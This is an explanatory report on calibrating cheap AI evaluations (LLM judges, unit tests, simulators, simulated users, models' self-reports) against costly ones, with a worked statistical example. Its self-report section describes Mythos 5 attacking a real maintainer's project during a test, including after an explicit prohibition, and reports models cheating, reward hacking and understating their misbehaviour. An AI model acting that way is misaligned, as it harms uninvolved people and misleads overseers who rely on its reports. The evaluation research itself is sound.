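# Cheap Proxy Evaluations as Priors for Costly Evaluations of AI Systems

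## What a cheap evaluation can say about a costly one

An evaluation of an AI system runs the system on a set of cases and scores the results. The scores that matter most tend to be expensive, because a specialist has to read every transcript, volunteers have to spend weeks in a laboratory, or someone has to reset the scene after a robot's failed attempt. Evaluators therefore often start with a cheaper measurement, called a proxy evaluation or proxy, such as an automated grader, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), a simulation, or the record of how earlier models did on the same test. The expensive evaluation that people want is called the costly evaluation.

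Evaluators must decide how much weight to give a proxy result when the costly result is not yet available or covers only a few cases. Ignoring the proxy wastes information, but treating its result as the costly one carries its errors into the conclusion. Some of the methods for giving it partial weight come from medical statistics, where an earlier trial of a drug can supply a starting estimate for the next one.

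The most common proxy for AI systems is a judge, a language model that scores another model's output. The usual reason for using one, given in the UK AI Security Institute's post *LLM judges on trial*, is that human grading is slow and expensive and the volume of evaluations keeps growing. The saving is large. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) report collecting 50,000 responses from five judge models for about $157 in total, or about 0.3 cents per response.

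In software, the usual proxy is a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether a code change behaves as required, and the costly evaluation is the judgement of a maintainer, who decides what goes into the project. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, which tests AI models, four maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI, most of which had already passed such tests. In biology, the proxy is a written benchmark and the costly evaluation is laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' strong benchmark scores with the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory for eight weeks, about half of them with access to the models.

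For robots, the proxy is a simulator. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a real robot arm and its simulated copy handle the same set of around 120 objects. Past results can also serve as a proxy. In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) predict a new model's scores on a benchmark from earlier models' scores on the same questions.

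"Cheap" and "costly" are relative terms. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak rater from a strong rater, and the strong rater may itself be an AI model, such as a larger one with more time to reason.

### Scores, spread and bias

In the notation of Angelopoulos and colleagues, H is a case's score on the costly evaluation and G is its score on the proxy. A case may be a transcript, a test question or an object on a table. The goal is normally to estimate the average of H over all cases. Often both scores are yes or no, coded 1 and 0, and that average is then a rate, such as the share of transcripts that experts call harmful.

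H is the target, but it is a noisy measurement too. Among the changes that maintainers reviewed, METR included 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them the second time.

Variance measures how spread out scores are, as the average squared distance from their mean. For a yes-or-no score with rate p, it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at a rate of 10% and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50%. Dividing the variance by the number of independent cases gives the variance of the average. The square root of that is the standard error, which is roughly how much a sample's average tends to differ from the long-run average.

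Proxy bias is the average of G minus H for a given system. A positive bias means that the proxy scores run too high.

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes whether cases with a high G also tend to have a high H. A constant offset doesn't affect it, so a judge that gave every answer exactly ten points too many would correlate perfectly with the experts and still have a bias of ten points. Correlation also depends, sometimes heavily, on which cases are included. When Badithela and colleagues tested one robot policy (the program that controls the arm) from four starting positions, simulated and real scores correlated at 0.59. When they left out the fourth position, the correlation fell to about −0.05. The fourth position was harder than the others both in simulation and on the real table. Simulated scores separated it from the other three but predicted very little about the differences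 among those three.

### What a prior is worth

A proxy result arrives before the costly one, so it naturally serves as prior information. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, defines the prior as a probability distribution that describes what people know about an unknown quantity before a study, and the posterior as the distribution that describes what they know afterwards. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the new data to produce the posterior.

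When the unknown quantity is a rate, a beta distribution is a convenient prior. Its two parameters, a and b, behave like counts of successes and failures already seen, and its mean is a / (a + b). Updating it means adding new successes to a and new failures to b.

A Beta(2, 8) prior on a bent coin's probability of heads has a mean of 20% and carries as much weight as ten tosses with two heads. If the coin is then tossed ten times and lands heads four times, the posterior is Beta(6, 14). Its mean is 30%, halfway between the expected 20% and the observed 40%, because the prior and the data each count as ten tosses. A Beta(20, 80) prior also has a mean of 20%, but it counts as a hundred tosses, so the same data move the mean only to 24/110, or about 22%.

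That weight is the effective sample size of the prior. For a Beta(a, b) prior on a rate, it is a + b, as *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) notes. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes it as the number of pseudo-observations needed to turn a vague prior into the one in use. In evaluating AI systems, the natural unit is one costly result, such as an expert review, so a prior with an effective sample size of 30 carries as much information as 30 reviews.

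A thousand judge scores should not count as a thousand expert reviews, but it is easy to treat them that way. The FDA has the same concern about trials in children that borrow data from trials in adults. Unless the analysis gives the adult results less weight, they would often determine the conclusion, whatever the children's data showed.

### Why more proxy scores do not remove bias

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a system's answers in the long run and experts would pass 70%, so the proxy bias is ten points. With 50 judge scores, the standard error of the judge's pass rate is 5.7 points, and the usual 95% interval around 80% runs from 69% to 91%, which is wide enough to include the experts' 70%. Collecting ten times as many scores cuts the standard error by a factor of √10, to 1.8 points. The interval then runs from 76.5% to 83.5% and excludes the right answer, 70%.

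The arithmetic behind this is short. If the cases are independent, the expected squared error of a proxy average, taken as an estimate of the costly average, is

bias² + Var(G) / n

where n is the number of proxy scores. In the example the typical error (the square root of that sum) goes from 11.5 points at 50 scores to 10.2 points at 500. No number of further scores can bring it below ten.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment that held a set of answers fixed and varied only the examples in the judge's instructions. When most of the examples showed an answer being accepted, measured accuracy on the benchmark NExT-QA rose by 26.8 points. When the examples were equally skewed towards rejection, the judge remained in line with human consensus. Scoring more answers with the same skewed prompt would not have corrected the inflated figure, because errors in the same direction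 don't cancel out. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, although the judge remained unreliable on individual answers.

Adding more judges helps little if they make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found majority voting among judges disappointing for this reason. It also found that stronger judges were less biased, but still biased. Reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of a small model's verdicts and 14.7% of a much stronger model's.

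Han and Kim measured how many verdicts each judge needed before it reliably picked the same winner as human voters between two AI systems. Two of the five judges did so with 25 verdicts per pair on 22 of 23 pairs. The other three failed to do so on 26% to 70% of the pairs with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Some of those pairs may only have been too close to call with 100 verdicts, but on others the judge's long-run preference was for the system that human voters liked less.

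Human labels and LLM judges tend to have opposite problems. According to *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), small human samples give confidence intervals too wide to separate real improvement from noise, while LLM judges introduce systematic error.

### Replacing, informing, choosing

How much damage a biased proxy does depends on the job it has.

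A team may replace the costly evaluation with the proxy. Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes, has built a version of this called AutoEval. It replaces human votes on a new system with the predictions of a reward model (a model trained to predict which answer people prefer) and leaves the rest of the ranking method unchanged. Replacement is the cheapest option, but also the most exposed to the proxy's bias, all of which goes into the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats raw judge estimates as generally biased and uses human-labelled cases to correct them.

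A team may instead use the proxy to inform the starting estimate, and then let costly results revise it. Drug developers did this in the phase 3 trial of Rebyota, a treatment to prevent recurrent *C. difficile* infection, by using a Bayesian model that included the phase 2 results. FDA cites the trial as an example of legitimate borrowing. Huang and colleagues do something similar when they build a prior for a new model from earlier models' scores. With this approach, the proxy's error affects the estimate less as costly results come in. For example, suppose a beta prior has an effective sample size of 50 and a mean ten points too high. The estimate will be five points too high on average after 50 costly results, and one point too high after 450.

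Evaluators can also use the proxy to choose which cases the costly evaluation should examine. Angelopoulos and colleagues send a case to the strong rater with a higher probability when the weak rater seems likely to be wrong about it. To keep the average unbiased, they divide each correction by the case's probability of being chosen, so corrections from rarely chosen kinds of cases count for more. A bad guess about where the weak rater errs then wastes expert time but does not bias the estimate, provided that every case has some chance of selection. If a team shows its experts only the transcripts that a judge has flagged, the others have no chance of selection, so the team will find harmful transcripts efficiently but won't know how many the judge missed.

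### Pairing by case and pairing by system

Deciding how far to trust a proxy requires paired data, meaning instances where both G and H are known. There are two ways to collect such data, and they are easy to confuse.

Pairing by case means scoring many transcripts from one system with both the proxy and the costly evaluation. These scores can show, for example, how likely an expert is to agree when the judge flags a transcript from that system. Pairing by system means collecting one pair of scores for each of many past models, such as its average on a benchmark and its result in a human trial. These scores can show whether models that do better on the proxy also do better on the costly evaluation.

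A judge can agree poorly with users on individual verdicts and still rank systems much as they do. Han and Kim measured both kinds of agreement on 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, in each of which a user had compared the answers of two anonymous systems and voted for one. They had the five judges vote on the same battles. Agreement on individual verdicts was poor, with Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement) ranging from 0.05 to 0.30. For the ranking of the nine systems, Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones) ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The judge with the highest kappa, 0.30, had a tau of 0.89, which means it ordered only two of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the users.

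A single user's vote is noisy, but disagreements that fall evenly on all systems average out. Errors that consistently favor or penalize a particular system remain. Judges built on two of Anthropic's larger models ranked Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, fourth of the nine systems, while human votes placed it seventh. Paired cases from one system cannot reveal this kind of bias because they contain no second system to compare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* makes the related point that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, since a correction that suits the first model may not suit the second.

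The same distinction arises in medicine with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements, such as blood pressure, that stand in for slow outcomes, such as death. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls for two kinds of evidence. The surrogate should correlate with the outcome across patients, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate should correlate with its effect on the outcome across trials. The first correlation can hold without the second. For example, patients with milder symptoms may fare better in the end, but a drug that relieves the symptoms may not improve the outcome. One trial is enough to study the correlation across patients, but studying the correlation between treatment effects takes several, as *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* explains. In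 this analogy, a new AI model is closer to a new treatment than to another patient.

Pairing by system also has weaknesses. The sample size is the number of systems, which is usually small, no matter how many transcripts each score is based on. With nine systems, the difference between a tau of 0.89 and one of 0.67 is only four pairs in a different order. The correlation also rises if the collection includes some very good and some very bad systems, as *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns, but the practical decision is often between two systems of nearly equal quality. The robot's fourth starting position raised the simulator's correlation in the same way.

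### The worked example

As a made-up example, suppose a team has 2,000 transcripts from one AI system and wants to know what share of them is harmful. A judge costs $0.05 per transcript and an expert costs $20. Running the judge on every transcript costs $100, but having experts read them all would cost $40,000, which the team can't afford. So the team runs the judge on all 2,000 and pays experts $4,000 to read a random sample of 200.

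On those 200 the team has both scores, paired by case:

| | Expert: harmful (H = 1) | Expert: harmless (H = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: flagged (G = 1) | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Judge: not flagged (G = 0) | 4 | 166 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

On the other 1,800 transcripts there is only the judge, which flags 216.

A reader could take any of three rates from the team's notes. The judge flagged 15% of the 200 shared transcripts (30), the experts called 10% of the same 200 harmful (20), and the judge flagged 12% of the remaining 1,800.

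The judge and the experts rated the same transcripts, so the gap between 15% and 10% comes entirely from their disagreement. This five-point gap is the proxy bias in this sample. It is a net figure, because the judge raised 14 false alarms and missed 4 harmful transcripts, a difference of 10 out of 200. A judge with 14 false alarms and 14 misses would have made more mistakes but shown no bias.

The gap between 15% and 12% has a different cause, since both figures come from the same judge scoring different transcripts. A random sample of 200 could easily produce this gap, which is only about 1.2 standard errors. Comparing the experts' 10% with the judge's 12% mixes the judge's mistakes with sampling variation. The two-point difference is therefore a poor estimate of the judge's bias, even though each figure looks like the best of its kind.

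## Choosing a proxy: what happened where both evaluations were run

The team in the worked example can correct its judge because experts read 200 of the same transcripts. Anyone choosing a proxy for a new evaluation lacks such data and has to rely on cases where other people ran both a cheap and a costly evaluation on the same thing. Published comparisons exist for software, biology, user studies, agent benchmarks and models' statements about themselves. The two evaluations match closely in some of these comparisons and barely at all in others, so how much a prior could have relied on the cheap result also varies.

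### Unit tests and maintainers' decisions

METR's study comes closest to the worked example, because maintainers judged the same code changes that the tests had scored. Each change was an attempt to fix an issue from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from twelve open-source software projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed changes for 95 of the issues. Five models had written the changes: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change.

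To allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted human changes that had already been merged. A model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time therefore gets a scaled score of 50%. All the human changes pass the tests, so scaling doesn't alter the test scores. On average, test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than acceptance rates before scaling and 24.2 points higher after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the scaled gap. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and that maintainers would have accepted its change on about 23%, or 33% after scaling.

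Scaling assumes that the maintainers' inconsistency reduces acceptances by the same proportion for AI-written changes as for human-written ones. The 68% baseline also comes from only 47 changes, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars leave out. Moving the baseline by one standard error in either direction would change the gap to about 20 or 27 points. The tests overstate acceptance either way, but how much they overstate it is less certain than the published standard error suggests.

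A larger uncertainty comes from the changes that failed the tests. Maintainers reviewed all 265 changes that passed but only 31 that failed, spread over 27 issues. In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every failing change. In fact, they would have accepted a failing change on one of the 27 issues, or 3.7%. METR found that correcting for this rate made little difference, but with so few cases, the 95% interval around it extends to about 19%. If maintainers would accept 19% of failing changes, the scaled gap would be about 12 points, half the published figure.

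Test scores also rose faster than acceptance rates from older models to newer ones, by 9.6 points a year. This result is much weaker, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. On one of the three projects, the trend was in the opposite direction.

Someone who had only a new model's test score could therefore have used the study to lower the starting estimate, but would have had little basis for adjusting the rate of progress. How far to lower the estimate is also unclear, because subtracting 24 points and multiplying by 0.58 (the ratio of 33% to 58%) both fit the average model in the study. For a model that passes 90% of the tests, the first method predicts a scaled acceptance rate of 66% and the second predicts 52%. The right correction may also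 depend on the developer, because METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. All of these figures describe first attempts, since the models did not get to revise their changes after a maintainer's comments, as a human contributor normally would.

### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the main outcome was whether a novice completed three tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to estimate the models' effect precisely. The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in the trial in a post hoc analysis, and estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The group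 with models also got further within the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in that group than in the internet-only group.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for work done on a computer. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

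Both studies concern novices, biology risks and models from around mid-2025, but they differ in too many other ways for a comparison to establish which kind of work models help with more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares them and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, which may well be right.

The two studies had different kinds of participants. Most people in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects. The computer study had two groups. Ten people with no science background answered written questions both with and without models, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience worked on long tasks, most of them on only one. Some participants in the computer study had already worked on evaluating or prompting language models, which could have made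 them better at getting help from the models. For one of the long tasks, the researchers gave participants the published paper describing the underlying method, while the laboratory group had to find its own protocols.

The two ratios also measure different things. In the laboratory, 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, so help could have multiplied the success rate on that task by at most about 1.8. A 4.16-fold gain in accuracy is possible only where unaided accuracy is below about 24%. Some of the difference between 1.42 and 4.16 could therefore come from how hard the tasks were without help, rather than from whether they involved physical work.

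If someone had used the computer study as a prior for the laboratory effect and given it full weight, the combined estimate would have been about 2.8-fold, which is above the top of the laboratory trial's own interval. This rough calculation treats both estimates as normal distributions on a logarithmic scale, with widths taken from their intervals. The prior would have outweighed the evidence from eight weeks of laboratory work by 153 people. The computer study could reasonably have supported an expectation that the effect was positive, but it provided little information about the size of the effect.

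A better pair of evaluations would have the same people attempt a task on a screen and then at the lab bench, or would both be run for several generations of models. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks that need software, includes one physical check. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote a protocol and ran it on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. This single success shows that a model's digital skill can carry over to physical work when a machine does the handling, but it doesn't measure how much the same model would help a novice who has to do the handling.

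Newer models may help novices more in the laboratory, but the September 2026 review still draws on the trial of mid-2025 models for that question. The effect of 1.42 was measured on those models, which are now more than a year old.

### Simulated users in place of people

Studies of how people use AI are slow because they need new participants for each version of a product. A language model can play the part of the user instead. Wang and Hu (2026) tested this in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* by repeating an earlier study, Rel-A.I., with simulated participants. In the original, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and chose whether to rely on the full answer or look the matter up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, such as law and college mathematics, and the answers began with strong, moderate or weak expressions of certainty.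 Each of the 15 combinations of subject and certainty has a published rate of human reliance.

The most accurate simulated user, built on the model Mistral Small, missed these rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. That error would matter less if the simulation still got the differences between subjects right, such as how much more people rely on answers about mathematics than on answers about law, but it missed those differences by an average of 8.3 points. Wang and Hu calculated that a second human study of the same size would be off by about 3.5 points. They did not run one, and their calculation assumes that every choice is independent, although each person made many.

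More damagingly, the simulation was less accurate than assuming that the subject makes no difference to reliance. That assumption gives an average error of 4.6 points, well below the simulation's 8.3. A product team that wanted to know how reliance varies by subject would have done better to ignore this proxy.

Another simulated user, built on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, ranked the 15 combinations much as people did. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, was 0.87. Most of that order comes from the wording. Whatever the subject, people relied on strongly worded answers more than 80% of the time and on weakly worded ones less than 15% of the time. A simulation can reproduce this order by reacting to confident language, and a researcher could have guessed it without running the simulation. The simulated user's average error was 30.9 points on the reliance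 rates and 19.6 on the differences between subjects.

All of these simulations used fairly small open models from 2024, and current models may imitate people better. They would still have to pass the study's test of predicting more accurately than an assumption of no effect.

### Cheap questions in place of agent benchmarks

An agent benchmark tests whether a model can carry out a long task with tools, such as fixing a bug in a large program. Running one takes special infrastructure and can cost thousands of dollars. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the scores of 14 models on four such benchmarks from the models' answers to 100 short questions.

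The questions came from 19 existing benchmarks, which together contain nearly 60,000. For each agent benchmark, PACE selects questions that rank the models in roughly the same order as the agent benchmark does. It also favours questions that account for much of the variation among the models across the whole pool. A regression then predicts a model's score on the agent benchmark from its scores on the chosen questions. To test the method, the researchers left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score.

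| Agent benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs with images) | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing tests) | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

Another way to save money is to run a random subset of the agent benchmark. PACE matched the accuracy of that approach at about a hundredth of the cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, one SWE-bench Verified issue costs about $1.19 to run, so the full benchmark costs about $600. The short items cost between 0.4 and 12 cents each, so a hundred of them cost at most about $12.

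These predictions would make good priors, and their errors on models left out of the fitting indicate how wide those priors should be. Song and colleagues say the main limit is that the predictions depend on new models being similar to those used to build the proxy. They warn that errors may grow for a model with a different architecture or training method, and they advise refreshing the set of models periodically.

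The test is also easier than it looks because the 14 models include closely related versions, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Kimi K2 and K2.5, and MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5. When the researchers left out one of these models, a closely related one usually stayed in. A model from a new developer would have no such match, so its error would probably be larger than the 3.80-point average.

The choice of items is another reason for caution. SWE-bench Verified tests bug fixing and involves only text, yet 65 of the 100 items that PACE selected to predict it test image understanding. According to Song and colleagues, those items happened to separate the strongest models best, while most models could already do the coding items. If a developer improved only a model's vision, the model's predicted bug-fixing score could rise while its real score stayed the same.

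PACE's target is also a proxy. PACE predicts how many issues a model will solve according to the tests, but METR's maintainers would have rejected many of those solutions. Anyone predicting maintainers' decisions from the short questions has to allow for the error in PACE's predictions and the difference between passing the tests and being accepted.

### A model's own account of what it would do

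Asking a model how it would behave is one of the cheapest evaluations. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. AISI later compared what the model did with what it said. It published an account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October 2026, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments in detail.

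The researchers made edited versions of a summary of the model's work up to the point of attack, adding evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. From each version, they let the model continue its task in some runs, with simulated tools so that it could do no harm. In other runs, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

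The statements changed with the evidence, and after about four edits Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But with all 16 edits in place, it still continued the attack in every run. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly forbade the attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

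The experiments cover only cybersecurity tasks, and models sometimes noticed that their environment was simulated. In a related set of 100 scenarios, newer Anthropic models attacked less but more often recognised that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. This uncertainty affects the newer models' good results more than it affects the mismatch in Mythos 5, which rarely mentioned such a test in its reasoning.

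The mismatch appears in ordinary behaviour too. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do things like give in to a user's pushback or lie under pressure, and compared the answers with measured rates on nine evaluations. The study covered 12 entries, some of them the same model with and without extra reasoning. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation of 0.28. The predictions seem to have contained some information about how AI systems behave in general, but very little about how each model differs from the others.

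Averaging other models' measured behaviour gave a much better prediction, with an average correlation of 0.53, but the correlation varied widely between evaluations. It was 0.89 for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, because models tend to do it in the same situations. It was −0.09 on one evaluation of whether agents follow a company's policies. Other models' behaviour would also have been a poor guide to the attack on the software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

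A judge can be a better proxy than self-report for the same target. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared both with human ratings of how models behaved. Judges' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.51 on average, while the models' self-descriptions barely correlated with them. Self-descriptions and human ratings correlated at −0.14 on how guarded a model is, a trait on which judges and people agreed especially well. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that higher questionnaire scores went with lower scores in behaviour for several traits.

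Models' self-reports tend to make their behaviour look better than it is. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the models' predictions were too low by 19 percentage points on average, and by 42 on one benchmark of harmful behaviour. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they handle their own mistakes. They chose the option of explicitly admitting a mistake in 96.4% of answers, but did so only 22.9% of the time when they made mistakes during tasks. AISI found in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably report it when asked. An admission of bad behaviour is therefore more informative than a denial, which should hardly change an evaluator's prior.

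### What to look for in a proxy

A good proxy measures the same thing as the costly evaluation, or as nearly the same as the budget allows. Unit tests check whether code works, but maintainers also care whether it is readable and fits the project, and METR found rejections on both grounds. Small changes in format can also have a large effect, even between two written tests of the same skills. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model, when the developers of a set of biology questions replaced it with a more realistic version in which models had to write their own answers and find information in files.

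PACE is a counterexample, since its visual puzzles predict bug fixing quite well. But the only reason to trust such a proxy is that its scores have correlated with the target's in the past. When a robot does badly in a simulator, an engineer can look at what went wrong and judge whether it would also go wrong on a real table, but a low score on visual puzzles doesn't show how a model's bug fixes would go wrong. A proxy that only correlates with the target therefore needs to be checked against the target more often.

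It also helps to know which way the proxy errs. Test scores have so far been higher than maintainers' acceptance rates, and models have predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than they showed. An evaluator can treat such a proxy as a rough upper or lower limit even without knowing the size of the error. Simulated users can't be used this way, because the direction of their error depended on which model played the user. Some almost never relied on an answer, and others almost always did.

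Whether a proxy has to get levels or rankings right depends on the decision. A company choosing between two models only needs the better one to score higher, so an error that affects both equally does no harm. A regulator checking whether the rate of harmful answers is below 1% needs an accurate level. A proxy can do well at one and badly at the other. The Qwen simulation ranked conditions well but missed the rates by 31 points. PACE had both its smallest error and its weakest ranking on SWE-bench Verified, probably because the models' scores were so close that small errors changed their order.

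The cost of finding out whether a cheap proxy works has to be subtracted from what it saves. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices, running one model on all four of PACE's agent benchmarks costs about $1,270, and running 14 models to build the proxy would cost nearly $18,000. Song and colleagues could use results from an existing leaderboard, but a team without such a source would need to evaluate about 14 further models with the proxy before it recovered that cost. For a single new model, running the agent benchmarks would be cheaper.

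The judge in the worked example does well on most of these points. It is given the same question and transcripts as the experts, it flagged too many transcripts rather than too few in the shared sample, and it costs a four-hundredth as much. With only one system, the team can't tell whether the judge would rank several systems correctly. The team should also ask whether the developer used the same judge in training, because a system can learn to avoid a judge's flags without becoming less harmful.

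## Collecting paired data and measuring the proxy's reliability

In the worked example, a mistake in choosing or labelling the 200 transcripts for the experts would affect every later calculation.

### Choosing and labelling the cases

The team should write its rubric, the rules for what counts as harmful, before anyone scores a transcript. If the experts revise the rubric halfway through, they may disagree with the judge only because they followed a different version. Using one rubric for all cases also seems to make a judge's errors easier to correct. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tried 17 correction methods on five datasets of human ratings. The hardest to correct was BiGGen Bench, in which every item has its own rubric.

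Experts should then read a random sample, or one for which the team has recorded each transcript's probability of selection. Suppose the team had instead picked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged transcripts. At the rates in the table, experts would find about 53 harmful transcripts in the flagged group and 2 in the unflagged group. The judge would seem to catch 96% of harmful transcripts rather than 80%, because the experts saw so few of the unflagged transcripts, where the misses are. Recorded probabilities solve this problem. Each flagged transcript in the sample stands for 2.46 of the 2,000 and each unflagged one for 17.54, and counting with those weights gives 76%. (It isn't exactly 80% because the judge flagged 12.3% of all the transcripts but 15% of the original random sample.)

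The experts should not see the judge's score. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations, and showed some of them labels proposed by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. These annotators often adopted the suggestions, and the models then scored significantly better against the resulting labels. The suggestions didn't save time either. On the main dataset, annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain part of the increase. Identifying themes is subjective, so the effect may be weaker where harm is obvious, but hiding the score takes no extra work.

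The cases used to tune the judge's prompt must stay out of the 200. With 200 cases and 91% agreement, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 2 points. If the team tried ten equally good prompts on the same cases and kept the best, chance alone could make that prompt look about 3 points better than it is. (The figure assumes that the prompts' errors are independent. Similar prompts share errors, so the gain from luck would be smaller.)

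Medicine's checklist for studies of this kind, which compare a test with a reference standard, is STARD 2015, described in *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*. Researchers have to define the cut-off for a positive result, state whether the people reading the test worked blind, explain how they handled missing results, and give confidence intervals. Judges also have missing results when an output contains no usable score. This happened in under 3% of outputs for most of the judges that Subasic and colleagues tested, but in up to 20% for one small model. If a judge fails mainly on difficult transcripts, leaving those transcripts out makes it look more reliable than it is.

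### What the 200 transcripts show

| Measure | Calculation | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (16 + 166) / 200 | 91% | 86% to 94% |
| Sensitivity: share of harmful transcripts that the judge flags | 16 / 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| Specificity: share of harmless transcripts that it leaves unflagged | 166 / 180 | 92.2% | 87% to 95% |
| Share of flagged transcripts that are harmful | 16 / 30 | 53.3% | 36% to 70% |
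| Share of unflagged transcripts that are harmful | 4 / 170 | 2.4% | 1% to 6% |

Agreement of 91% is only one percentage point higher than a program that never flagged anything would achieve. That program would agree with the experts on the 90% of transcripts that are harmless and miss every harmful one.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0 for a program that never flags anything and 1 for a perfect judge. For the judge in the example, it is 0.80 + 0.922 − 1 = 0.72. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is the same information on a different scale, here 86%. J suits comparisons between systems because it is the fraction of a real difference that appears in the judge's flag rates. If one system's rate of harmful transcripts is 10 percentage points higher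 than another's, and the judge has the same error rates on both, its flag rate will be about 7.2 points higher for the first system.

Another useful summary is the squared correlation, which measures how much a flag reveals about the expert's verdict. For yes-or-no scores, the correlation is

(16 × 166 − 14 × 4) / √(30 × 170 × 20 × 180) = 0.61

and its square is 0.37. Before looking at the flag, the variance of the expert's verdict is 0.090. Within the flagged and unflagged groups, it averages 0.057, which is 37% lower. Most of the uncertainty about a single transcript therefore remains after the judge has scored it.

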